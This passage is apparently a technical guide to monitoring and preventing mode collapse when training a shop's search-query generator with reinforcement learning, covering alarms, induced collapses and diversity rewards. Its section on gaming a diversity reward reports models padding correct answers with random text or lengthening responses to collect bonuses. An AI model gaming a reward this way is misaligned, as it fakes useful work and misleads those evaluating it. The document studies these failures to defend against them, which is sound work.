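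1. Sample one checkpoint several times with different random seeds, or resample its inputs, to estimate sampling error.
2. Measure each category at the same training step in several healthy runs. The average is the expected value for that step, and the standard deviation is the normal variation.
3. For each category, set a limit some number of standard deviations below the expected value.
4. Lower the limit to allow for the number of categories and checkpoints.
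5. Sound the alarm only if readings stay below the limit for several checkpoints.

Suppose the expected effective number for running shoes is 12. Estimates from repeated samples of one checkpoint have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the underlying values vary across healthy runs with a standard deviation of 0.4. The total standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Sampling more queries would reduce only the 0.3, so the total can't fall below 0.4.

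The expected diversity has to come from healthy runs because good training also reduces diversity when it removes poor queries. A team with no healthy runs can start by comparing the diversity of the trained model's good queries with that of the reference model's good queries.

With 40 categories and 30 checkpoints, each run produces 1,200 readings. If each has a 5% chance of falling below its limit by accident, the shop will get about 60 false alarms per run. To reduce the expected number of false alarms to about 0.06, it has to set each limit 3.9 standard deviations below the expected value, assuming normally distributed errors. For running shoes, the limit is then 10.05.

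The limit can be much tighter if the alarm requires three consecutive low readings. With each reading more than 1.8 standard deviations low, the limit for running shoes rises to 11.1, and the expected number of false alarms is about 0.05 per run. This calculation assumes that errors at successive checkpoints are independent, but they are partly correlated because the panel uses the same inputs each time and a run that starts low tends to stay low. The real false alarm rate will therefore be higher.

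*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains a research agent to make 75 or more tool calls per task, adds a second condition. It declares collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in the reward. This avoids alarms while the agent is still improving, but it also makes the warning come later. The alarm would never go off for a query generator whose relevance score keeps rising as its output narrows.

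An upper limit on diversity is useful too. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied how tightly training restricts each update and found that performance on math worsened both when entropy collapsed and when it rose out of control. For the shop, a sudden rise in diversity could mean noise or copying from shopper profiles.

### The 50% rule

The simplest alarm uses one fixed limit everywhere. One rule of thumb, attributed to Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, calls for action when fewer than 50% of the responses in a group are unique. Whether or not the figure comes from data, it can't suit every group size. These are the expected percentages for the ten-query example:

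| Group size | Reference model (effective number 10) | β = 0.1 (6.7) | β = 0.05 (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 57% | 26% |
| 16 | 51% | 42% | 19% |
| 32 | 30% | 28% | 14% |

The rule does not adjust for group size, so a generator that has lost a third of its variety passes on average in groups of eight, while the healthy reference model fails in groups of 32. It also does not adjust for category, so a narrow category such as fencing masks might fail from the start.

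A limit set relative to the reference model, such as 20% below that model's value for the same category and sample size, fixes both problems. It still has to allow for the variety that healthy training removes. Because the limit is applied to each reading separately, it can also miss a small loss that persists.

### A worked CUSUM chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small shortfalls until together they are too large to be chance. At each checkpoint t, the shop computes

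S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (μ_t − x_t)/σ − k)

Here x_t is the reading, μ_t the expected value at that checkpoint, σ the normal variation and k an allowance for noise. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a limit h. Engineers usually set k to half the smallest shift they want to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a loss of one standard deviation. With h = 8, a standard approximation gives about 19,000 readings between false alarms, or about 0.06 false alarms in 1,200 readings. The single-reading limit and the three-in-a-row rule have similar false-alarm rates, so the three methods can be compared fairly.

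Suppose the effective number for running shoes declines as follows, with μ = 12 throughout and σ = 0.5:

| Checkpoint | Effective number | Shortfall in standard deviations | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 12.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
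| 10 | 10.8 | 2.4 | **8.1** |
| 11 | 10.6 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| 12 | 10.2 | 3.6 | 13.5 |
| 13 | 9.7 | 4.6 | 17.6 |

At checkpoint 8, for example, the shortfall is (12 − 10.9)/0.5 = 2.2, so the sum rises by 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7, from 3.6 to 5.3. The CUSUM alarm triggers at checkpoint 10. The three-in-a-row rule doesn't trigger until checkpoint 12, because the readings at checkpoints 7 and 9 are above 11.1. No reading falls below the single-reading limit of 10.05 until checkpoint 13. If the shop saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and harm begins at checkpoint 16, the lead times are 300, 200 and 150 steps.

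The CUSUM chart has little advantage in a sudden collapse. If the effective number fell from 12 to 6 between two checkpoints, the single-reading limit and the CUSUM would both trigger at the second checkpoint, and the three-in-a-row rule would trigger two checkpoints later.

The sum can raise a false alarm because it also adds up harmless differences. A healthy run whose effective number is always 0.4 below average has a shortfall of 0.8 standard deviations. This adds 0.3 to the sum at every checkpoint, so the sum crosses h = 8 after 27 checkpoints. The shop should therefore start with the textbook value of h and adjust it by replaying healthy runs.

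### Replaying old runs and causing new collapses

The shop can replay past runs from the stored queries, letting the alarm use only the data available up to each checkpoint. It should choose the alarm's limits using some of the runs, then test them unchanged on the others. Otherwise, it could keep adjusting the limits until they fit chance patterns in a few old runs.

*Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a frozen rule can be tested. It studies systems that retrieve documents to help a language model answer questions. Choosing more varied documents helps when the nearest ones are near-copies of each other, but can hurt otherwise. The paper's rule computes the Vendi Score of the k nearest documents and diversifies only if the score is below the number of separate pieces of evidence the question needs. For a question that needs two documents,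 the threshold is 2.

They therefore did not tune the threshold, though they did tune the diversification method on 20% of the queries. They then froze the method and tested the rule on the remaining 80%. They report that the rule also worked without retuning on other datasets, encoders and selection sizes. As a check, they let the threshold vary freely. The best value was close to the number of pieces of evidence, and a wide range of nearby values performed about equally well. This is reassuring, since a threshold that works only at one exact value probably won't transfer.

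The rule is easier to apply than the shop's alarm because it checks one set of documents at a time, with no trend to follow, and Brouillette and colleagues took the number of required pieces from the benchmarks' annotations. But the shop could also base its limit on the number of needs a page should cover. If a page should cover at least six, the alarm could sound when the effective number of needs falls below six. The Vendi Score can't be compared directly with that limit, because eight running-shoe needs scored only 3.0 in the earlier example.

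#### Deliberate collapse

Most teams will have too few collapsed runs to test an alarm, so they have to cause some. The simplest method is to weaken the KL penalty by lowering its coefficient, β. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generation, derives an optimal output distribution of the same kind as the one for queries and notes that it shrinks to the single best-scoring output as β approaches zero. The effect of β is less predictable in practice. Kirk and colleagues found that raising it reduced diversity, so teams have to check that each run did collapse. They can also try to cause collapse by training for several times longer than usual.

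Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) offer two other methods in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. Training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, they gave the entropy bonus a negative coefficient of −0.001, which rewarded the model for low entropy and made the collapse worse. In other runs, they updated the weights up to four times on each batch instead of once. Under the default settings, the extra updates made entropy fall faster and the training reward rise further, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests improved by less than 1%, and the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts fell. The extra updates are probably the better test for the shop, because they raise the reward while narrowing the model's range of outputs.

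Deliberate collapses may happen faster than natural ones, so their lead times may not apply to natural collapses. The healthy runs should include some in which diversity fell because the generator dropped poor queries, since these are the hardest to tell from collapse.

Invented results for eight collapsed and 12 healthy runs might look like this:

| Measure | Collapses caught before harm | Median lead time when caught | Healthy runs with a false alarm |
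|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 8 of 8 | 700 steps | 11 of 12 |
| Effective number of queries | 7 of 8 | 300 steps | 2 of 12 |
| Vendi Score | 6 of 8 | 250 steps | 2 of 12 |
| Relevant coverage, small falls | 5 of 8 | 100 steps | 1 of 12 |

Token entropy has the longest lead time and misses no collapses, but it is useless at this limit because its alarm also sounds in nearly every healthy run. Lead time alone can't rank the measures, since an alarm that sounded at the first checkpoint of every run would have an even longer one. The shop should adjust the limits until all the measures have the same false-alarm rate and then compare lead times, counting a missed collapse as a lead time of zero.

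Twenty runs are also too few for precise conclusions. Catching seven of eight collapses gives a 95% confidence interval of 47% to nearly 100% for the detection rate, and two false alarms in 12 runs give an interval of 2% to 48% for the false alarm rate. These results could rule out token entropy at its current limit, but they could not rank the effective number above the Vendi Score.

### Entropy and reward in reasoning models

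Most of the evidence on timing concerns entropy in models trained to reason. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty by default. They tracked token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, averaged over the tokens it writes. Performance on held-out problems closely followed

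R = −a·e^H + b

where R is performance, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Since e^H is roughly the effective number of choices for the next token, performance rises in a straight line as that number falls. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, for example, the model would score 33% at an entropy of 1 and could never exceed 50%, the score at an entropy of zero.

For one model family, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of about 1%. This predicts where improvement will stop, but it doesn't show that falling entropy precedes a loss of quality. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. An alarm that compared entropy with the reference model's would therefore probably have sounded while performance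 was improving fastest.

They also caution that the relationship may not be universal, and later work supports them. Jin and colleagues measured their model's entropy before training and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below that level. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus, so the model could improve without losing entropy. Across tests, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for programming to +0.63 for following instructions.

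Entropy was more consistently correlated with the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. The correlation was positive on all five mathematics tests, at 0.13 to 0.59, but negative on the other two tests. The chance of at least one success in many attempts resembles catalogue coverage more than average accuracy does, so this modestly supports using entropy to detect lost range.

Experiments that directly change entropy give conflicting evidence on whether low entropy causes harm. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a stronger entropy bonus prevented early collapse and improved test results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites opposite findings, including a study in which minimising entropy improved performance.

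### Measured lead times

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report some of the few lead times measured in training steps. They trained small language models to play simple games and tracked the spread of rewards among 16 attempts from the same starting position. In a game of crossing a frozen lake, the spread fell sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90, a lead of 50 steps. In a gambling game, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, and the reward peaked around step 120. In a box-pushing puzzle, both collapsed near step 10, so the spread gave no warning.

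These dates come from the curves of finished runs rather than a limit set in advance, so they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. Tracking reward spread would require no extra scoring by the shop, since training already scores groups of queries. But reward spread is ambiguous because it is zero both for eight copies of one query and for eight different queries that all get full marks.

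*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, reports that a multi-turn search model's number of turns per task rose sharply about 15 steps before its reward fell. Verma suggests treating 1.5 times the usual number as a warning, but calls this a rule of thumb based on four failed runs. The book's summary lists one of those runs as crashed or unstable and another as having learned nothing, so it is unclear how many had a reward collapse to predict. The number of turns also doesn't measure diversity, and testing the rule would require counting how often healthy runs cross the same limit.

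In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues report that a measure of how strongly a model's reasoning depends on its input fell well before task success did, while entropy for a fixed input stayed high. This is a reason for the shop to set a separate alarm for diversity across inputs.

None of these studies measured lead time in a query generator. The Bing experiment described earlier came closest. Entropy fell and coverage got worse, but the experiment did not establish which happened first. Early warning is therefore still a hypothesis for query generators, and each team has to test it on its own runs.

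The earlier arithmetic on sample size gives a reason to expect some lead time. A large sample still contains most of the queries that have become rare, so concentration should show in the query frequencies well before products disappear from the results. But part of this lead is an artefact of the sample size, because a page built from only a few queries loses products sooner. To avoid overstating the lead time, the shop should measure harm on as many queries as its pages use.

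### Token entropy beside the query-level measures

Token entropy takes the least compute to track because training code can calculate it at every step, whereas the panel needs thousands of extra generations per checkpoint. Jin and colleagues found that it was strongly correlated with the diversity of their model's responses. But entropy depends on how the generator words its queries as well as which queries it writes.

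Suppose the generator writes ten equally likely queries of five tokens each that differ only in the first token. The total entropy is log 10, or 2.30, and the average per token is 0.46. If training adds five predictable tokens to every query, such as a phrase about free delivery, the average halves to 0.23. The effective number of queries is still 10, and they may retrieve the same products as before. The opposite error is also possible, because token entropy can be high when a generator words one need in many ways.

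| Signal | What it needs | Likely timing | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Values from training | Earliest, but falls in healthy runs too | Length, wording and across-input collapse |
| Effective number of queries | Panel samples | Early, as frequencies shift | Paraphrases |
| Embedding spread | Panel samples and a text encoder | Early if the Vendi Score counts repeats | Needs that the encoder can't separate |
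| Relevant coverage | Panel samples, a retriever and an independent judge | Latest in large samples | Products outside the labelled set |

The timings in the table are inferred from how each measure works, and neither they nor the lead times have been tested for query generators. A sensible arrangement is to run the probe panel early if token entropy falls sharply, but to trigger the alarm only on the query-level measures.

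## Responding to an alarm, and the effect of rewarding diversity

An alarm for running shoes may mean that the generator is collapsing, but an unlucky sample or an updated text encoder can also trigger one. The shop should pause training and run the fastest checks first:

1. Sample again from the checkpoints that triggered the alarm, using new random seeds.
2. Rule out changes in the inputs, sampling settings, encoder and retriever.
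3. Read queries from the categories that fell furthest.
4. Have the independent judge score the queries, and recompute diversity among the good ones.
5. Decide whether to continue, return to an earlier checkpoint or change the training.

### From a new sample to a decision

In the earlier CUSUM example, the alarm sounded at checkpoint 10. The last three readings were 10.9, 11.3 and 10.8, an average of 11.0 compared with an expected 12. Bad luck probably contributed to them, because low readings trigger the alarm, so the shop should take a new sample from each of the three checkpoints and judge the fall by those alone. Averaging the new samples cuts the sampling error from 0.3 to about 0.17. If the new average is 11.7, much of the fall was noise. If it is 11.0 again, sampling error can't explain the fall, and ordinary variation between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4, is a possible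 but unlikely explanation.

The reference model is a good control for the next check because its weights never change. The shop first rescores that model's stored queries. If their spread or coverage has changed, then the encoder, the retriever or the index has changed. If neither has changed, the shop samples new queries from the reference model. A drop in their diversity suggests a change in the inputs, the prompt or the sampling settings. If the new queries are as varied as before, the trained generator is the likely cause of the alarm.

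Someone should then read queries from the five categories where diversity fell most and from two chosen at random, alongside the reference model's queries for the same inputs. The random categories show what normal output looks like. It helps to hide which model wrote each list, since a reader who expects narrowing will probably find some. Reading can reveal causes that the measures don't show, such as a normalisation rule that merges different products or a stock phrase at the end of every query.

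The independent judge's scores usually settle the decision:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Only poor queries have disappeared | Continue, and monitor diversity among good queries |
| Good queries have become rare, and an earlier checkpoint is relevant enough | Use the earlier checkpoint |
| Good queries have become rare, and no earlier checkpoint is relevant enough | Return to an earlier checkpoint and change the training |

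Returning to the checkpoint just before the alarm usually doesn't go back far enough. A CUSUM chart roughly estimates the start of the decline as the point just after the sum was last zero. In the example, the sum was last zero at checkpoint 3, so the decline probably began around checkpoint 4, six checkpoints before the alarm. Resuming from before the decline with the same settings would probably lead to the same result, because the objective that narrowed the output hasn't changed.

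### A stronger KL penalty

The simplest change is to raise β, which keeps the generator closer to the reference model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that β can't rise freely, because a model that stays close to the original also stays less well matched to people's preferences. The closed-form solution gives an idea of how much room there is. In the earlier invented example, the reference model writes eight good queries 8% of the time each and 12 poor ones 3% of the time each. Suppose the training judge gives one good query 1.0, the other seven 0.9 and the poor ones 0.3:

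| β | Best query | All poor queries together | Effective number of good queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 8% | 36% | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 14% | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 19% | 3% | 7.9 |
| 0.05 | 51% | 0% | 5.2 |
| 0.02 | 95% | 0% | 1.3 |

At β = 0.2, the generator writes almost no poor queries and still writes the good ones almost equally often. This works because 0.2 is larger than the 0.1 gap between good queries but much smaller than the gap of at least 0.6 between good and poor ones. If the judge's scores for good and poor queries overlap, no value of β will separate them as cleanly. Since Kirk and colleagues saw diversity fall when they raised β, the shop should try a few values in short runs.

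### Choosing different preference pairs

With DPO, the choice of preference pairs determines what the generator learns. In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) added pairs of lists with similar predicted clicks but clearly different diversity, and marked the more varied list as preferred. Because the click scores nearly match, these pairs mainly teach the generator to vary its suggestions. A separate model, trained on human-labelled examples, scored the diversity of each list. They gave the loss from these pairs a weight of 0.1, alongside the loss from ordinary click pairs.

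In Baidu's assistant, where users see three suggestions at a time, the results were:

| Training | Change in click-through rate | Relevance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| DPO on predicted clicks | +60% | 91.2 | 65.7 |
| Full method with diversity pairs | +70% | 94.6 | 86.0 |

DPO on clicks alone raised relevance by almost 11 points and lowered diversity by 20. The full method, which added diversity pairs, kept the relevance gain and restored diversity. It also gave more weight to pairs with a large click gap and recalibrated the click predictor between rounds, so these results can't be attributed to the diversity pairs alone. When Min and colleagues removed only the diversity component, diversity dropped notably and clicks dropped slightly.

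To build each preference pair, Lanchantin and colleagues sample a pool of outputs for one input and score them. The preferred output is the most unusual of those near the top of the score range, and the rejected output is the most typical of those near the bottom. A parameter ρ sets the width of each group as a share of the score range. If scores for running-shoe queries run from 0.15 to 0.95 and ρ is 10%, every query above 0.87 belongs to the top group. If "cushioned marathon shoes" scores 0.95 but is common, and "shoes for wet trails" scores 0.90 but is rare, ordinary DPO prefers the first and this method prefers the second.

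Their simplest test asked a model 10,000 times for a random person's name, city and occupation. On average, 24.1% of the original model's valid answers for each attribute were distinct. Ordinary DPO with freshly sampled pairs reduced this to 8.5%, while the new method raised it to 54.1%, with almost the same quality score. That version picked unusual outputs by word frequency, which is close to what the test counted. Picking them by the model's own probability gave 46.3%, so the choice of measure explains only a small part of the gain. However, the task was easy because every valid answer earned the same reward, so the model could vary its answers without lowering its reward.

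On a harder task, listing five words for a story with a given title, the method with ρ = 30% produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but quality was 6.4% lower. Changing β in ordinary DPO never gave as much diversity at the same quality. For the shop, this suggests trying new pairs before a stronger penalty. A query can be rare because it is misspelt or odd, so the top group should contain only queries the shop would use.

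### Penalising similar queries in one list

Many generators write a whole list of queries at once, which allows training to act on the similarity between them. Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, trained a model at Alibaba's international business to suggest searches after a shopper clicks on a product. While the model was learning to imitate example lists, they added a penalty to its loss:

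loss = imitation loss + λ × average similarity between queries in the list

The penalty raised APD, one of the two diversity measures, from 68.2 to 73.0, and the share of distinct word pairs from 78.9% to 83.0%. A query counted as relevant, or a hit, if it matched the one the shopper had clicked or shared at least 60% of its words with the title of the product the shopper went on to click. The hit rate for the first query in the list fell from 78.3% to 78.0%, but for the whole list it rose from 93.5% to 93.8%. Both changes are small enough to be chance. Results were best at about λ = 0.1, and larger values reduced relevance.

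They also sampled from the model at a high temperature, filtered the results and trained on what was left. Removing this step lowered APD by 3.3 points and the hit rate for the first query by 2.4 points, so the step improved both variety and relevance.

### Rewards for queries and for lists

Reinforcement learning often gives a list a single reward, so a good query can lose probability because of weak neighbours. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AIGQ*, separated the two levels in a system that suggests searches on Taobao's homepage. Each query gets an advantage from its own score, compared with queries in the same position in the other sampled lists. The list gets a second advantage, which includes a penalty for near-duplicates:

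advantage = (query score − position mean) / position SD + λ × (list score − list mean) / list SD

Their direct model, which writes queries without a reasoning step, gave these results:

| Version | Query hit rate | Category hit rate | Different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.044 | 0.431 | 7.5 |
| GRPO with one advantage per list | 0.063 | 0.391 | 4.7 |
| GRPO with query and list advantages | 0.068 | 0.470 | 6.7 |

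Ordinary GRPO raised the query hit rate by 43% but cut the number of product categories by 37%. This result and the Baidu figures are some of the clearest evidence that training for relevance narrows the range of queries a model generates, although both studies compare finished models rather than checkpoints. The category hit rate also fell, so at least some of the lost categories were ones that users wanted. The new rewards recovered most of the range of categories and improved both hit rates. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty for near-duplicates, because the separate query advantages changed at the same time.

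Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReList*, put diversity directly into the reward. Their model reads a post on a content platform and writes five related searches. The reward is zero if the format is wrong or any query falls below a relevance threshold. Otherwise it adds a click score, the average distance between the five queries' embeddings and two other terms. They then varied the recipe:

| Version | Click score | Relevance | Diversity |
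|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 5.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Click score weighted three times as much | 6.05 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| No diversity reward | 6.26 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| No relevance threshold | 4.50 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Click score without rescaling | 9.21 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The collapsed version in the last row has the highest click and relevance scores, so a team without a diversity measure would have chosen it. It had a diversity reward, but the raw click score has no upper limit and outweighed it. Raising a query's raw score from 5 to 9 adds 4 points, while the diversity reward can add only about 1. The full version first passes the click score through a sigmoid, which limits it to between 0 and 1. The same increase then adds less than 0.01, so once a query is likely to attract clicks, the generator gains more from variety than from raising the click score further.

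### Crowded clusters across a batch

A penalty within one list can't prevent the generator from writing the same varied list for every category. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, compare outputs across a whole training batch. In their system, one model writes questions that help to train another. They group questions that share many word sequences, and subtract from each question's reward

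penalty = size of its cluster / size of the batch

In a batch of 160 questions, the repetition penalty takes 0.006 off the reward for a unique question and 0.5 off the reward for each of 80 near-copies. The reported results cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the penalty contributes. The penalty also misses paraphrases, because it compares only words.

Under GRPO, the shop would have to apply such a penalty early, while some of the samples for a category still differ. If all eight samples for tents are "top rated products on sale", they all lose the same amount and the penalty cancels out.

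### How a generator can game a diversity reward

A diversity measure can warn of mode collapse when training does not reward a high value, because the measure then falls if useful variety disappears. Once the measure is part of the reward, the optimiser also reinforces any easy change that raises it, so the measure can stay high even as useful variety is lost.

The formula used to reward diversity may let a model score well with little variety. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained models to recommend a city to visit and sampled each model 100 times. With a reward for quality alone, the model kept recommending the same city. With an added reward for mean pairwise distance, two cities dominated. A reward based on a determinant, det(L + I), produced the most variety. Here L is the matrix of similarities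 between responses and I is the identity matrix.

Four responses with idealised embeddings show why the two formulas behave differently:

| Four responses | Mean pairwise distance | det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 5 |
| Two identical pairs, pointing in opposite directions | 1.00 | 5 |
| Two identical pairs at right angles | 0.50 | 9 |
| Four different responses at right angles | 0.75 | 16 |

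Among sets of four responses, the mean distance, with self-pairs included, is highest when two opposite responses each appear twice. The determinant is the same in that case as when all four responses are identical, and it is highest when the four are unrelated.

A better formula did not prevent the model from exploiting the diversity reward in another way. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward for the correct final answer, it learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant text. This text changed the response's embedding but not its answer, so the model earned a diversity reward without adding useful variety. They then replaced the answer check with a reward model that scores the response.

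The shop could see the same behaviour with a relevance score based on retrieved products. If a keyword retriever ignores words that appear in no product description, the generator can add random words to "running shoes" without changing the results. The unique-query count and the embedding spread would both rise while the shopper saw the same 20 shoes. A reward for different relevant products, as in LEAPS, is harder to exploit this way because the random words retrieve no new products.

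#### Rewarding only correct responses

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tested which responses should receive a diversity bonus. They call their method DIVER. It trains mathematics models with GRPO and rewards a response for differing from the others in its group, either in wording or in the equations it uses. They compared four rules:

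| Responses that earn the bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| All | Responses became extremely long and test accuracy dropped severely |
| Wrong ones only | The same |
| All, with a penalty for length | Length stayed under control but accuracy was still poor |
| Correct ones only | Training avoided both problems |

Responses grew longer because a longer response has more room to differ from the others. The penalty stopped the model from earning the bonus through length, but the model could still earn it without solving the problem. When only correct responses could earn the bonus, three versions of DIVER averaged 42.3 to 43.1 on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7 for a version of GRPO that encourages exploration in a less specific way.

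Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that their bonus, whatever its weight, leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof looks unsound for complete responses. It treats the bonus as a series of changes in diversity as the model writes, but these changes add up to the diversity of the finished response, which differs between responses. If a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus has a weight of 3, a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.5 scores 1.5, while a correct answer with a diversity of zero scores only 1. Restricting the bonus to correct responses prevents this, along with a cap on the bonus and a weight that shrinks during training.

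The shop can do the equivalent by giving a diversity bonus only to queries above a relevance floor. *ReList* applies such a threshold to a whole list, and without it the model gained diversity by writing irrelevant queries. LinkedIn's rule against copying is a similar check. These checks fail, however, if they overlook part of the output. The mathematics model wrote random text after a correct answer, so a bonus for correct responses would have rewarded that text too. The judge that applies the check therefore has to read the entire query.

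### A measure kept out of training

A shop that rewards diversity should keep at least one other diversity measure out of both the reward and the choice of checkpoints. This measure should use another encoder or a different way of grouping queries, such as a judge model that assigns them to a fixed list of needs. Changing only the formula is not enough, because if the reward uses mean pairwise distance and the alarm uses the Vendi Score from the same encoder, random words can raise both.

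By this standard, the studies above vary in strength. Bi and colleagues measured diversity with nearly the same formula they used to reward it, and took the click and relevance scores from the reward models. Their figures show that training improved what it optimised, but are weaker evidence of what users got. A two-week live test found about 1% more clicks, but it didn't include a version without the diversity reward. Xu and colleagues penalised near-duplicate queries but measured diversity by counting product categories, so their evidence that range recovered is more independent.

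Choosing checkpoints by a diversity metric also makes the metric less reliable, even when the model is never trained on it. Suppose the true diversity of 30 checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.4, and the encoder's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The readings then have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the highest will be about 1.0 above the average, with about 0.65 coming from real diversity and 0.37 from encoder error. Sampling again with new seeds won't expose the error, because the encoder will make the same kinds of errors on the new queries. Using an independent encoder probably would. The metric also becomes less reliable, though more slowly, when a team adjusts β or the diversity weight after each run to improve the held-out figure.

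The alarm is open to this problem too, since every return to an earlier checkpoint uses its measure to choose a model. The shop can limit the damage by giving each measure one job:

| Job | Possible measure | When the shop uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Embedding distance within a list | Every training step |
| Alarm | Effective number of queries and relevant coverage | Every checkpoint |
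| Release check | Effective number of needs, grouped by a judge model | Once for each model that may go live |

A release check used to reject one model after another gradually becomes a selection tool as well. The shop should record each use and replace the measure after several rejections, for example with a new judge model or a new list of needs. It can apply the new measure to the stored queries from earlier checkpoints to keep the history.
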